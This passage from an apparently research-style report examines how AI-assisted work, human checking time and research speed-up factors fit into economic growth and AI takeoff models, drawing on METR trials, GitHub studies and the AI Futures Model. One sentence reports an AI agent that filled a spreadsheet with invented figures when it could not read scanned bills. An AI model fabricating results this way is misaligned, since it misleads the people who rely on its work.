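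Work that fails only the checking test stays in the model. Firms may still deploy the AI because it is cheap and looks productive, but its unverified output uses up resources without adding value. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality. A translation agency that stopped reading its AI's pages would look more productive until clients discovered the mistakes. GATE would count all of those pages as output.

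Catalini and colleagues write that society's capacity for verification strictly caps the value AI can produce. The labor equation is less strict, because it multiplies its two brackets. This gives an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough verified AI work can always make up for scarce human checking. If α is one half, a hundredfold increase in the second bracket raises effective labor tenfold, even if people check no more than before.

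The verifiable share doesn't impose a cap either. It depends on whether checking a task is affordable, not on whether people have enough hours to check all the output. Once translation passes both tests, doubling the number of agents doubles the verified pages in the equation. A strict limit would need a further condition that checking can't take more hours than people have available.

In this model, unlike all the others, people's ability to check AI can deteriorate. People build up experience through education combined with practice, either on routine work or in simulations, and that experience gradually fades. If AI takes over the routine work, beginners get less practice, and there will be fewer experts to check the AI later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Today's experts also produce training data whenever they correct an AI, and that data helps the AI replace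 them.

Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. This supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that the remaining workers have become worse at checking. They also think AI could provide much better simulated practice than most beginners get today, which would have the opposite effect.

### Continuous productivity without assistance

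In Jones and Tonetti's model, the productivity of machines affects a task only once machines take the task over. The model can look like another one in which AI helps by degrees, because that productivity is different for every task and rises smoothly over time.

Suppose the translator earns $40 an hour and takes an hour to translate a page. The cost of having a machine produce an acceptable page, with no human help or checking, falls from $400 to $80 and then to $41. The machine's productivity has risen almost tenfold, but the agency still doesn't use it, so output hasn't changed. When the cost falls to $39, the agency gives the machine the whole task.

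This happens because their task equation adds human and machine work together. An extra hour of the translator's time therefore produces the same number of additional pages whether the agency has no machines or a thousand. In a formula for assistance, the number of pages she adds in that hour has to depend on the software.

A model that leaves out assistance can also be wrong about when a task becomes fully automated. With software that cuts the translator's time to 25 minutes, a page costs about $17 in wages. A machine that works alone now has to be cheaper than the assisted translator, so a price of $39 is no longer low enough. Better assistance can therefore delay full automation of a task while making the task cheaper.

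Jones and Tonetti find that switching a task from people to machines brings no immediate gain in productivity, because the switch happens when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machines doing the task keep improving. They estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of people. If US businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, almost all of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared.

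Despite this, growth accelerates very slowly in the main simulation. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19 percent higher in 2060. That is about 0.2 extra percentage points of growth a year over the first twenty years and 0.7 over the next twenty. Output per person is very similar for 75 years in all three versions of the distant future that were simulated, including one where income becomes infinite and one where people keep a few tasks forever.

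Complementarity is again the reason, since most of the tasks that limit output are ones people still do. Assistance would speed up those tasks, so adding it to the model might well raise the early part of the curve. It's hard to say by how much, because ChatGPT's estimates of past automation may already include some work that people do with machines.

### An AI that is right 90 percent of the time

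A 90 percent success rate is close to current forecasts for AI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study Krass describes, had workers judge AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from their own occupations. The AI's work was good enough to use without edits in 47 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the type of job. If the trend continues, that figure would reach 80 to 95 percent for most such tasks by 2029.

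Suppose an AI decides whether an insurer should pay a claim and gets nine in ten right, while human clerks get 98 in 100 right. The models treat it very differently:

| Model | How the 90 percent enters | Consequence for the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Only through costs measured in a trial | If claims cost 30% less with AI help, the saving is 30% |
| Li and colleagues | As uncertainty left for the clerk | The AI saves 62% of the time spent deciding, or all of it if the insurer accepts 90% accuracy |
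| Ide and Talamàs, AI works alone | As knowledge of 0.9 | One expert supports 20 AI agents, and more computing power means more decisions |
| Ide and Talamàs, AI advises | As knowledge of 0.9 | Clerks who take the AI's advice get nine claims in ten right, and the number of clerks limits output |
| Catalini and colleagues | Not directly | All the AI's work counts if checking is affordable, and none if it isn't |
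| Jones and Tonetti | As slightly lower machine productivity | The AI takes all the claims as soon as a correct decision costs less than a clerk's |

The 62 percent figure assumes that approval and rejection are equally likely at the start, and that the AI and the clerks are equally sure of every answer. The figure of 20 agents again assumes that requests take up half an expert's time and that the AI can identify which claims it can't handle.

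Of these, Li and colleagues' model would be the easiest to connect to a takeoff model. Model size multiplied by the number of training steps measures training compute, which Davidson's model and GATE already track. A forecaster could let human time on each task fall gradually as effective compute grows, until the AI is accurate enough to automate the task fully. The forecaster would also have to add time for checking, let wages and output change, and replace the estimates from image recognition with ones for language and research.

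A takeoff model could include Acemoglu's savings as an increase in what each person produces, but nothing in his formula makes those savings grow with computing power. Ide and Talamàs have a useful test for which kind of AI should add output without extra people. Their full model would be awkward to include because the simulation would have to recalculate every year who works for whom and at what wage. Catalini and colleagues already link AI labor to computing power and production, so their framework needs fewer new connections, but it needs measured costs and a limit on total checking hours. Jones and Tonetti already have a growth model with automated research. Its rule for combining people and machines within a task is the same as GATE's, so borrowing that rule wouldn't add assistance.

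Success rates alone aren't enough to fit any of these models, because the rates leave out the time people spend checking the AI's work. A forecaster would also need to know how the total time people spent changed as the AI's accuracy improved, preferably for the same people doing the same tasks with successive versions of an AI.

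## How much automation assisted work is equivalent to

Suppose someone times the same people with and without AI and finds that an acceptable output takes them 60 percent as long with AI. Davidson's model and GATE can't use that result directly, because their input is the share of tasks that are automated. A forecaster would first have to work out what share of tasks would have to be automated to raise output by the same amount. The conversion below is this report's own calculation, using the constant-elasticity formula with Davidson's best guess for ρ, −0.5.

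### From human time to output

Let a be the share of tasks in which AI helps, and h the fraction of the original human time that each of these tasks still takes. An hour spent on an assisted task then produces 1/h times as much as before. The number of workers stays the same, workers move freely between tasks, and the AI costs nothing.

People move until an extra hour would add the same amount to total output in every task. With this value of ρ, that happens when each assisted task has h^(1/3) times as many workers as each unassisted one. Putting the resulting quantities into the formula gives output relative to an economy without AI:

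output = [a × h^(1/3) + (1 − a)]^(−3)

(For other values of ρ, replace 1/3 with −ρ/(1 − ρ) and −3 with (1 − ρ)/ρ.)

If AI helps with half of all tasks and h is 0.6, the cube root of h is 0.843, the bracket is 0.922 and output rises 1.28-fold. This is close to 1.25, the lowest gain from fully automating 20 percent of tasks in Davidson's toy economy, because saving 40 percent of the time on half of the tasks frees 20 percent of all working hours, and so does automating 20 percent of the tasks. If people spread those hours so that the quantity of every task rose equally, output would rise 1.25-fold in both cases. The small extra gain comes from doing relatively more of the assisted tasks, which now take less time.

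| Remaining human time (h) | Output, half of tasks assisted | Output, 90% of tasks assisted | Workers still on the assisted 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 2.01 | 4.07 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2.55 | 7.2 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 4.46 | 39 | 66% |
| 0.001 | 6.01 | 146 | 47% |
| 0 (full automation, unlimited AI) | 8 | 1,000 | 0% |

The automated share that matches a gain of 1.28 depends on how much AI is running. The formulas from Davidson's toy economy give 22 percent if AI only keeps pace with the human tasks, and 8 percent if computing power is unlimited. In the unlimited case, the equivalent share is a × (1 − h^(1/3)).

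Either match can fail once computing power grows. If 22 percent of tasks were automated, more computing power could eventually raise the gain from 1.28 to 2.08. With assisted labor, the gain stays at 1.28 unless better AI also lowers h. A modeler who enters 22 percent may therefore get this year's output right but overestimate it in later years. Entering 8 percent avoids this, but understates the gain until the model has enough AI for the automated tasks to stop limiting output.

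### The last tenth of human time

When AI cuts the time people need for 90 percent of tasks to a tenth, output is about 7 times as high as without AI. When unlimited AI fully automates those tasks, output is 1,000 times as high as without AI. Removing the last tenth of the human time therefore multiplies output by another 139.

The last column of the table explains most of this. At an h of 0.1, four in five people still work on the assisted tasks, because the economy does about nine times as much of each one and people have to check all of it. Even when each task takes people a thousandth of the original time, nearly half the workforce still works on them. Only when h reaches zero can everyone move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, which then have ten times as many workers. That accounts for a factor of ten, and the other factor of 100 arises because the output of the automated tasks is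 now so plentiful that it no longer limits total output.

That factor of 100 requires unlimited computing power. If AI produced only as much per task as the enlarged groups of workers, full automation would raise output tenfold, which isn't very far above 7. So the immediate gain from removing the last human check can be modest. Most of the difference comes later, as computing power keeps growing and human work no longer limits output.

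The size of the difference also depends heavily on ρ. With ρ = −2.33, which corresponds to Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, assistance raises output 6.2-fold and full automation only 27-fold. Automating the last tenth still multiplies output by 4, rather than by 139. The result for assisted labor hardly changes, so it is the safer of the two numbers.

### Assumptions behind the formula

Free movement of labor between tasks adds little to these gains, but only when tasks can replace each other fairly well. If nobody could change tasks, the gain of 1.28 would fall to 1.27 and the gain of 7.2 to 6.8, because assistance doesn't leave anyone without work. The forecast therefore changes little if a translator spends the time she saves on more translations. With ρ at −2.33, tasks are harder to substitute, and keeping everyone in place reduces the second gain from 6.2 to 2.6.

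A more important simplification is that the formula gives every assisted task the same h. If every task in the economy takes people half as long, output doubles. If half the tasks need no human time and the other half take as long as before, the average saving is also one half, but output can rise eightfold with unlimited AI. A forecaster who knows only the average saving from a trial can't tell which case applies.

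The toy economy also has no machines or buildings. If physical capital gets Davidson's weight of 50 percent and its quantity stays fixed, a gain of 1.28 shrinks to about 1.13. The formula leaves out any feedback from higher output to better AI. It treats h as a constant, although people who check nine times as many outputs may well become tired or careless. It also assumes that assisted output is as good as unassisted output, which is a problem for nearly every attempt to measure h.

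### Trials that time people

The most direct way to find h is to time people on comparable tasks with and without AI. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. According to Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling*, 16 developers worked on 246 real issues in projects they knew well. The developers chose the issues, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

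In an update on its research, METR (2026) restates its earlier finding that AI made the tasks take 19 percent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), which gives an h of 1.19. A growth model would treat such tasks as unassisted, because a developer who knew this would stop using AI for them. But the result applies to early 2025 tools and to people who already knew their code extremely well.

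METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They did more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. For the returning developers, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. This gives an h of 0.82 for the returning developers and 0.96 for the new ones, though both intervals include the possibility that AI saved no time.

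METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so the trial didn't record them. If those 2 hours were all the developer's own time, h was 0.1 for such an issue.

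Clock time is also becoming a worse measure of human time. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, and struggled to say how long they had spent on each task. Takeoff models should count the time a person gives to a task, since that is what limits output. If an agent runs for an hour but needs five minutes of the developer's attention, h is low, even if the developer could have finished the task in 50 minutes without the agent.

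Asking people how much time they save gives much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. Angels Den reports that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that such answers may not match reality.

The gap between speed and value makes sense even if everyone answered honestly. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but without AI the researcher might never have built it. The time saved on the dashboard is real, but it is weak evidence of how much time AI saves on the work the researcher was already doing. The conversion formula uses the old task weights, so it should use the time savings on that older work.

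Outside programming, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the screens of 48 freelancers doing 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The freelancers could use any tools, and those who used AI for particular steps were 24.3 percent faster than those who worked without it. Those who had AI do the whole process were 17.7 percent slower, partly because of the time they spent checking and debugging.

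This fits the idea that AI can take over more of the work without saving more human time. An automated share based on how much the AI produced would be higher in the second group, even though its h is above 1. But the evidence is very limited. About a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the comparison is between about nine people and about three. They also chose their own way of working, and Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled people were more likely to hand everything over to AI.

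AI agents working alone took 88.3 percent less time than people on tasks that both completed correctly. This doesn't imply an h of 0.12, because no human time went into those runs and the agents succeeded far less often than the freelancers. In one case, an agent couldn't read some scanned bills and filled a spreadsheet with invented figures. Someone would have to find such errors before using the work, and the study didn't time that.

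The formula treats AI as free, but in the same study, people charged $24.79 per task on average and the two agents with known costs came to $0.94 and $2.39, or 4 and 10 percent of that. Paying for this computing has roughly the same effect on an economy as a higher h. If every automated task still cost 5 percent of the old price, automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output about 12-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Cheaper computing would gradually raise that limit.

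Earlier experiments mostly found larger savings than METR did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites randomized trials in which programmers were 21 to 56 percent faster on isolated tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review that puts most task-level productivity gains at 15 to 50 percent in work such as customer support, law, consulting and writing. Most of those estimates come from studies of early chatbots and autocomplete tools.

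| Evidence | Remaining human time (h) | Output if half of all tasks had this h |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 1.19 | 1, if people stop using AI |
| METR, follow-up, returning developers | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| METR, follow-up, new developers | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Wang and colleagues, AI for some steps | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Wang and colleagues, AI for the whole process | 1.18 | 1, if people stop using AI |
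| Programming trials cited by He and colleagues | 0.44 to 0.79 | 1.12 to 1.47 |
| Review cited by Demirer and colleagues | 0.67 to 0.87 | 1.07 to 1.22 |

In the table, "faster" means less time per task, except in the last row, where the gains are in output per hour. No row comes close to an h of 0.1. This may reflect the age of the tools, and which tasks people are willing to do without AI, as much as what current AI can do.

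### Studies that count output

Newer studies often follow people through their normal work and count what they produce. This avoids METR's recruitment problem, because nobody has to give up AI for half their tasks, but it doesn't give a value for h.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for approval. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include records of who used AI tools and how much.

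Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may not be due to AI, so He and colleagues compared developers' output after adopting AI with their own output before, and with that of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and most of the rest grew with accumulated use. The size is uncertain, because two stricter statistical methods give average increases of only 14 and 18 percent, though He and colleagues think these understate an effect that grows over time.

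Dividing 1 by 1.46 gives an estimate of 0.68 for h, which assumes that developers worked the same hours, spent all of them on pull requests, and produced the same kind of pull request to the same standard. None of these assumptions is quite true. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that h was lower than 0.68, but developers were also active on about one more day a month, which suggests that it was higher. The data don't include meetings or design work.

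The standard of checking changed even more. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Reviews in which a person wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Each reviewer still had twice as many pull requests. The company therefore saved human time partly by checking each change less. That part of the saving shouldn't count as a fall in h, because a fall in h should mean that AI needs less checking.

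The rate at which developers reversed their changes didn't rise, so the company may have been right that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. If nobody reads a change and it works, the reviewing step is automated, but it will take longer to find out whether the change works.

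Even a perfect measure of output per person couldn't separate h from the share of tasks it applies to. A 1.46-fold increase could mean that AI helps with all tasks at an h of 0.68, or with half of them at an h of 0.44. If AI is unlimited, it could also mean that AI fully automates 12 percent of tasks and doesn't help with the rest. These figures treat the company as a small economy with ρ at −0.5. All three cases give the same output per person in April 2026, but they lead to very different forecasts of what better AI would add.

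The answer also depends heavily on what is counted, as the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues shows. (Mert Demirer also co-wrote the model of chained tasks.) They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The last column gives the h one would get by wrongly treating each count as output per hour.

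| What the study counts | Increase | Apparent h |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 0.06 |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 0.26 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | 0.36 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times | 0.77 |

The same people with the same tools seem to need between 6 and 77 percent of their former time. Releases are probably closest to output in a growth model, but a release can contain one small fix or a year of work. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

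Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production model that does have a term for assisted labor. At each stage, from writing lines to making a release, useful input is

B × (time spent producing) + min(AI output, φ × time spent reviewing)

B is how much AI speeds up a person's own work, and φ is how much AI output a person can review in the time it used to take to produce one unit. For reviewed AI work, h is 1/φ. Because of the minimum, AI output beyond what people can review adds nothing. GATE lacks this limit. As φ grows without bound, review time approaches zero and the stage approaches full automation.

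They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, even lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 for the whole economy. At 0.25, the conversion formula gives a 6-fold gain when AI helps with 90 percent of tasks at an h of 0.1, and a 22-fold gain when it fully automates them. The estimate is for software on GitHub, so it isn't strong evidence about the rest of the economy. It also assumes that developers don't move the time they save to later stages. If they do, the data would probably point to a lower elasticity.

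He and colleagues think that studies disagree partly because they differ in length and setting. At their company, AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. That fits METR's finding that AI slowed work on mature projects, and the speedups in trials with isolated tasks. If they are right, a single h for "programming" would be misleading.

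### How good the output has to be

Every measure of h depends on what counts as an acceptable output, and so does the automated share. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, make this unusually easy to see. In their study, which Krass described, workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings, covering 6,648 tasks from the O*NET database and 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025. (Krass's figures came from an earlier version and differ somewhat.)

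The workers rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing. A 7 meant a manager would accept it as it was, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

| Quality bar | AI answers that pass | Rough share of all O*NET tasks | h if each attempt takes 10 minutes of an hour-long task |
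|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, if necessary after editing | At least 90% | At least 56% | Depends on the editing |
| Just good enough without edits | 60% | 38% | 0.28 |
| As good as an average worker's | 50% | 31% | 0.34 |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 17% | 0.62 |

Only the second column describes what the study measured, and the 90 percent in its first row is an inference from the spread of the scores. Mertens and colleagues looked only at tasks where GPT-4 predicted that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10 percent, which were 62.6 percent of O*NET tasks. The third column adjusts for this by counting the other tasks as zero. It also gives every task the same weight, whereas Davidson weights tasks by pay.

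The share of work that "AI can do" ranges from 17 percent to well over half, depending on the standard used. Davidson starts takeoff at 20 percent, so by this crude count the same models could be above or below his threshold. But none of these percentages is an automated share in his sense. A 60 percent success rate could mean that AI always succeeds at 60 percent of tasks, or that it succeeds 60 percent of the time at all of them. Most of the work needs no human time in the first case, while someone has to check everything in the second.

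The evidence is closer to the second case. Success falls surprisingly little as tasks get longer. On the fitted curve for the best models of mid-2024, the success rate was about 67 percent for tasks that take a person six minutes and 44 percent for tasks that take five days. If success depended only on length, a modeler who called a task automated at 40 percent success would count nearly all of these tasks, and one who required 70 percent would count none. The automated share would eventually jump under either threshold, even if AI improved gradually.

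Assisted labor responds more gradually to the same change of standard. The last column of the table shows this using the chaining model's formula t/q, the human time per attempt divided by the attempt's chance of success. The ten minutes are a made-up figure. A stricter bar raises h from 0.28 to 0.62. If half the economy's tasks were like this, the gain in output would fall from 1.77-fold to 1.26-fold, a large drop that still leaves some gain.

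Mertens and colleagues didn't time how long people would need to check or correct the answers, so we can't get h from their ratings. Their setting was also easier for AI than most office work. Each task came with all the information needed to do it, which excludes tasks that require someone to find the right file or talk to a colleague, and answers were limited to 700 words. But the newest models in the study are from August 2025, and later ones would probably score higher.

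If the trend continues, they expect the best models to produce work as good as an average worker's in 85 to 96 percent of cases by 2030, and in close to 100 percent only around 2035. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

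## Assisted AI research: automated share or speed-up factor

Translators who work faster with AI produce more translations, so a forecast that leaves out assisted labor in translation misses some output. Leaving it out of AI research also makes the forecast's later models arrive too late, because a researcher who works faster with AI brings forward the next model, which may help her even more. This error grows with every generation of models.

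In Davidson's 2023 best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about twelve years if only people's growing investments drive progress, and about five if AI also automates research and production. The difference comes entirely from the automated share, so on the strict reading of his definitions, AI that makes researchers faster without replacing them at any task can't shorten takeoff.

### A share and a factor

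Suppose 100 people work on AI software at a company, and with AI help they get as much done as 150 would without it. If someone still checks everything, no research task counts as automated, and Davidson's formula gives a research input of 100.

The alternative is to skip the tasks and estimate the research speed-up factor, also called uplift, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. Here the factor is 1.5, no matter who wrote the code and who checked it. The factor describes assisted labor much better than an automated share does, but it doesn't explain how the speed-up will change. A forecaster can use a model with an automated share to calculate how additional computing power raises research input, but a forecaster with only a factor has to find a trend for it.

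How much research speeds up also depends on which tasks become faster. Programmers who write code twice as fast don't double the speed of research, because someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for them to run.

The all-or-nothing mistake can also appear in safety assessments. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and objected that the report's argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates AI research.

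### The AI Futures Project's model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. To qualify, AIs working without human help must be as productive as the company's present programmers would be without AI. After that, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can do all the research.

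Before the first milestone, people and AI share the coding. The amount of coding task i that gets done is

G_i = L_i + η_i × C_i

L_i is the number of people working on the task, C_i is the computing power that runs AI on it, and η_i (eta) is how much of the task each unit of computing power does. η_i is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, and then it rises. GATE's rule for adding people and digital workers is nearly the same. The constant-elasticity formula then combines the tasks, with ρ at −2.

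Extra coding labor speeds up research much less than proportionally. The model first takes roughly the square root of coding labor, because twice as many programmers working in parallel don't finish twice as fast. Doubling the labor then counts as having about 1.41 times as much. The model combines this with computing power for experiments, which is mildly complementary to coding. If the two have equal weight (a value chosen here for simplicity), doubling coding labor lets the company run only about 1.19 times as many experiments.

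None of these equations has a term for a programmer who checks AI-written code. AI assistance affects the parameters through the data the forecasters use to set them, especially since their August 2026 update.

The original version set the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a coding task can be before AI usually fails at it. AI Futures Project now sees serious problems with this method because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. The update adds two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, and the forecasters give uplift the most weight.

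A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, gives median estimates of 2 for the present uplift, 20 for the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and five months for the excess over 1 to double. After t months,

uplift = 1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(t/5)

It makes sense to subtract 1 before doubling, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. On these numbers, uplift is 3 after five months, 5 after ten, and 20 after about 21. Other starting values give different waiting times:

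| Present uplift | Where the number comes from | Months until uplift is 20, doubling every 5 months | Months until uplift is 20, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's developer trial | 44 | 31 |
| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labor | 24 | 17 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 | 9 |

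If the present uplift exceeds 1 by only half as much as Kokotajlo thinks, the automated coder arrives just one doubling later. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the length of every doubling in the forecast.

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic staff, who put their uplift at 1.25 with one model and at 4 with another that Anthropic released about seven months later. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean. Between the two, the uplift in excess of 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the second model was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it to five, partly because two colleagues he respects think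 growth is slower.

The forecasters accept that the staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration has grown. That is correct if people overstate the excess by the same proportion each time, but the exaggeration may well have grown. As AI agents improve, people give them more work they would never have done by hand, and METR's survey suggests that such work raises reported speed more than it raises value.

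### From speed-up back to automated share

The full model uses the present uplift and its growth rate to calculate how the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute. It therefore converts a speed-up that comes partly from assisted labor into an automated share.

With ρ at −2 and unlimited AI, an uplift of 2 corresponds to an automated share of 37 percent, and an uplift of 20 to 86 percent. If AI only keeps pace with the human tasks, the shares are 50 and 95 percent. But a company whose programmers do every task in half the time with AI help, and check everything, would also have an uplift of 2, and its automated share would be zero. Without its programmers, that company's AI could do none of the tasks, while AI in a company that reached the same uplift through automation could still do more than a third of them.

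A commenter on the August update raised almost this objection. He asked how a speed-up could show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers, since with no programmers there is no work to speed up, and any multiple of zero is zero. He suggested that evidence of AI working independently should count for far more.

He is right that uplift alone doesn't show whether the company could fire everyone. If every task still took a twentieth of the human time it used to, uplift would be 20 and the company would still need people. The forecasters' method is still reasonable if the need for checking fades as uplift rises. An AI that needs only three minutes of human attention per hour of work is probably fairly reliable, though those minutes may include the decisions that AI is worst at.

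One of the forecasters has a related worry that the bottleneck could be how well AI judges evidence and whether it does what people intend. Problems in these areas have already held uplift down, so the trend may account for them. But if AI improves more slowly in these areas than in technical skill, they could become the main constraint and slow the growth in uplift. These problems are also a large part of why people check AI's work.

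### Starting from full automation

The question of assisted labor mostly doesn't arise in Davidson's later work at Forethought, a research organization. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written with Thomas Houlden in 2025, is about AI that improves itself faster and faster without additional computing power. AI Futures Project lists it among models of what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, when experiments no longer have to wait for a person to check the AI's work.

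Davidson and Houlden treat the speed-up before full automation as a starting condition, the "gradual boost". AI Futures Project contrasts this with its own model, which follows progress from the present and so has already calculated the speed-up by the time it reaches full automation. A separate starting condition is sensible for estimating how far the explosion would go, but a model that starts this way can't predict how soon assisted researchers will bring the explosion about. It also needs an assumption about how much progress those researchers will have made by then, because the easiest improvements to algorithms may already be gone.

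### When feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even though the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. It doesn't treat full automation as the dividing line. It uses this concept instead of "recursive self-improvement", which usually means AI helping to build better AI, though people disagree about how strong the effect must be to count.

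In their basic model, algorithms improve through the work of people and AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up work on algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Assistance enters through the middle term. If a better model lets the same researchers get more done, research effort rises, whether or not they still check the results. The condition can therefore be applied without an automated share. Under this condition, acceleration isn't guaranteed even once AI can do all the research, because further improvements may become too hard to find.

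Cunningham and colleagues estimate two of the terms. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled every year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. This gives a return to research of about 1, so doubling research effort should eventually double efficiency. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

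For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or add about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Even if this is true, it comes to only 9 percent per point, too little to sustain acceleration. The table repeats the calculation for other speed-ups. Its last column shows how fast algorithms would eventually improve compared with a world where AI gave no help, if the number of researchers and their computing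 power kept growing as before:

| Speed-up over 16 points | Extra research effort per point | Strength of the loop | Eventual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| About 12 times | 15% | 1 | No limit |

(The last column ignores the extra help that comes from larger training runs, and assumes that each elasticity stays constant.)

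A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.56, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without AI's help. Ignoring the loop because it is below the threshold for sustained acceleration would be the same mistake as counting assisted tasks as zero.

The loop depends more on how much the speed-up factor rises than on how high it already is. Suppose AI doubled research effort once and the speed-up never rose again. With a return to research of 1, algorithms would end up twice as efficient as they would have been otherwise, a gain equal to about eight months of progress at the current rate. AI Futures Project found that its older model had wrongly assumed that a constant uplift of 2 would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. Correcting this, and using lower estimates of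 the speed-up from early AI, delayed the predicted arrival of a milestone similar to the automated coder by about two years.

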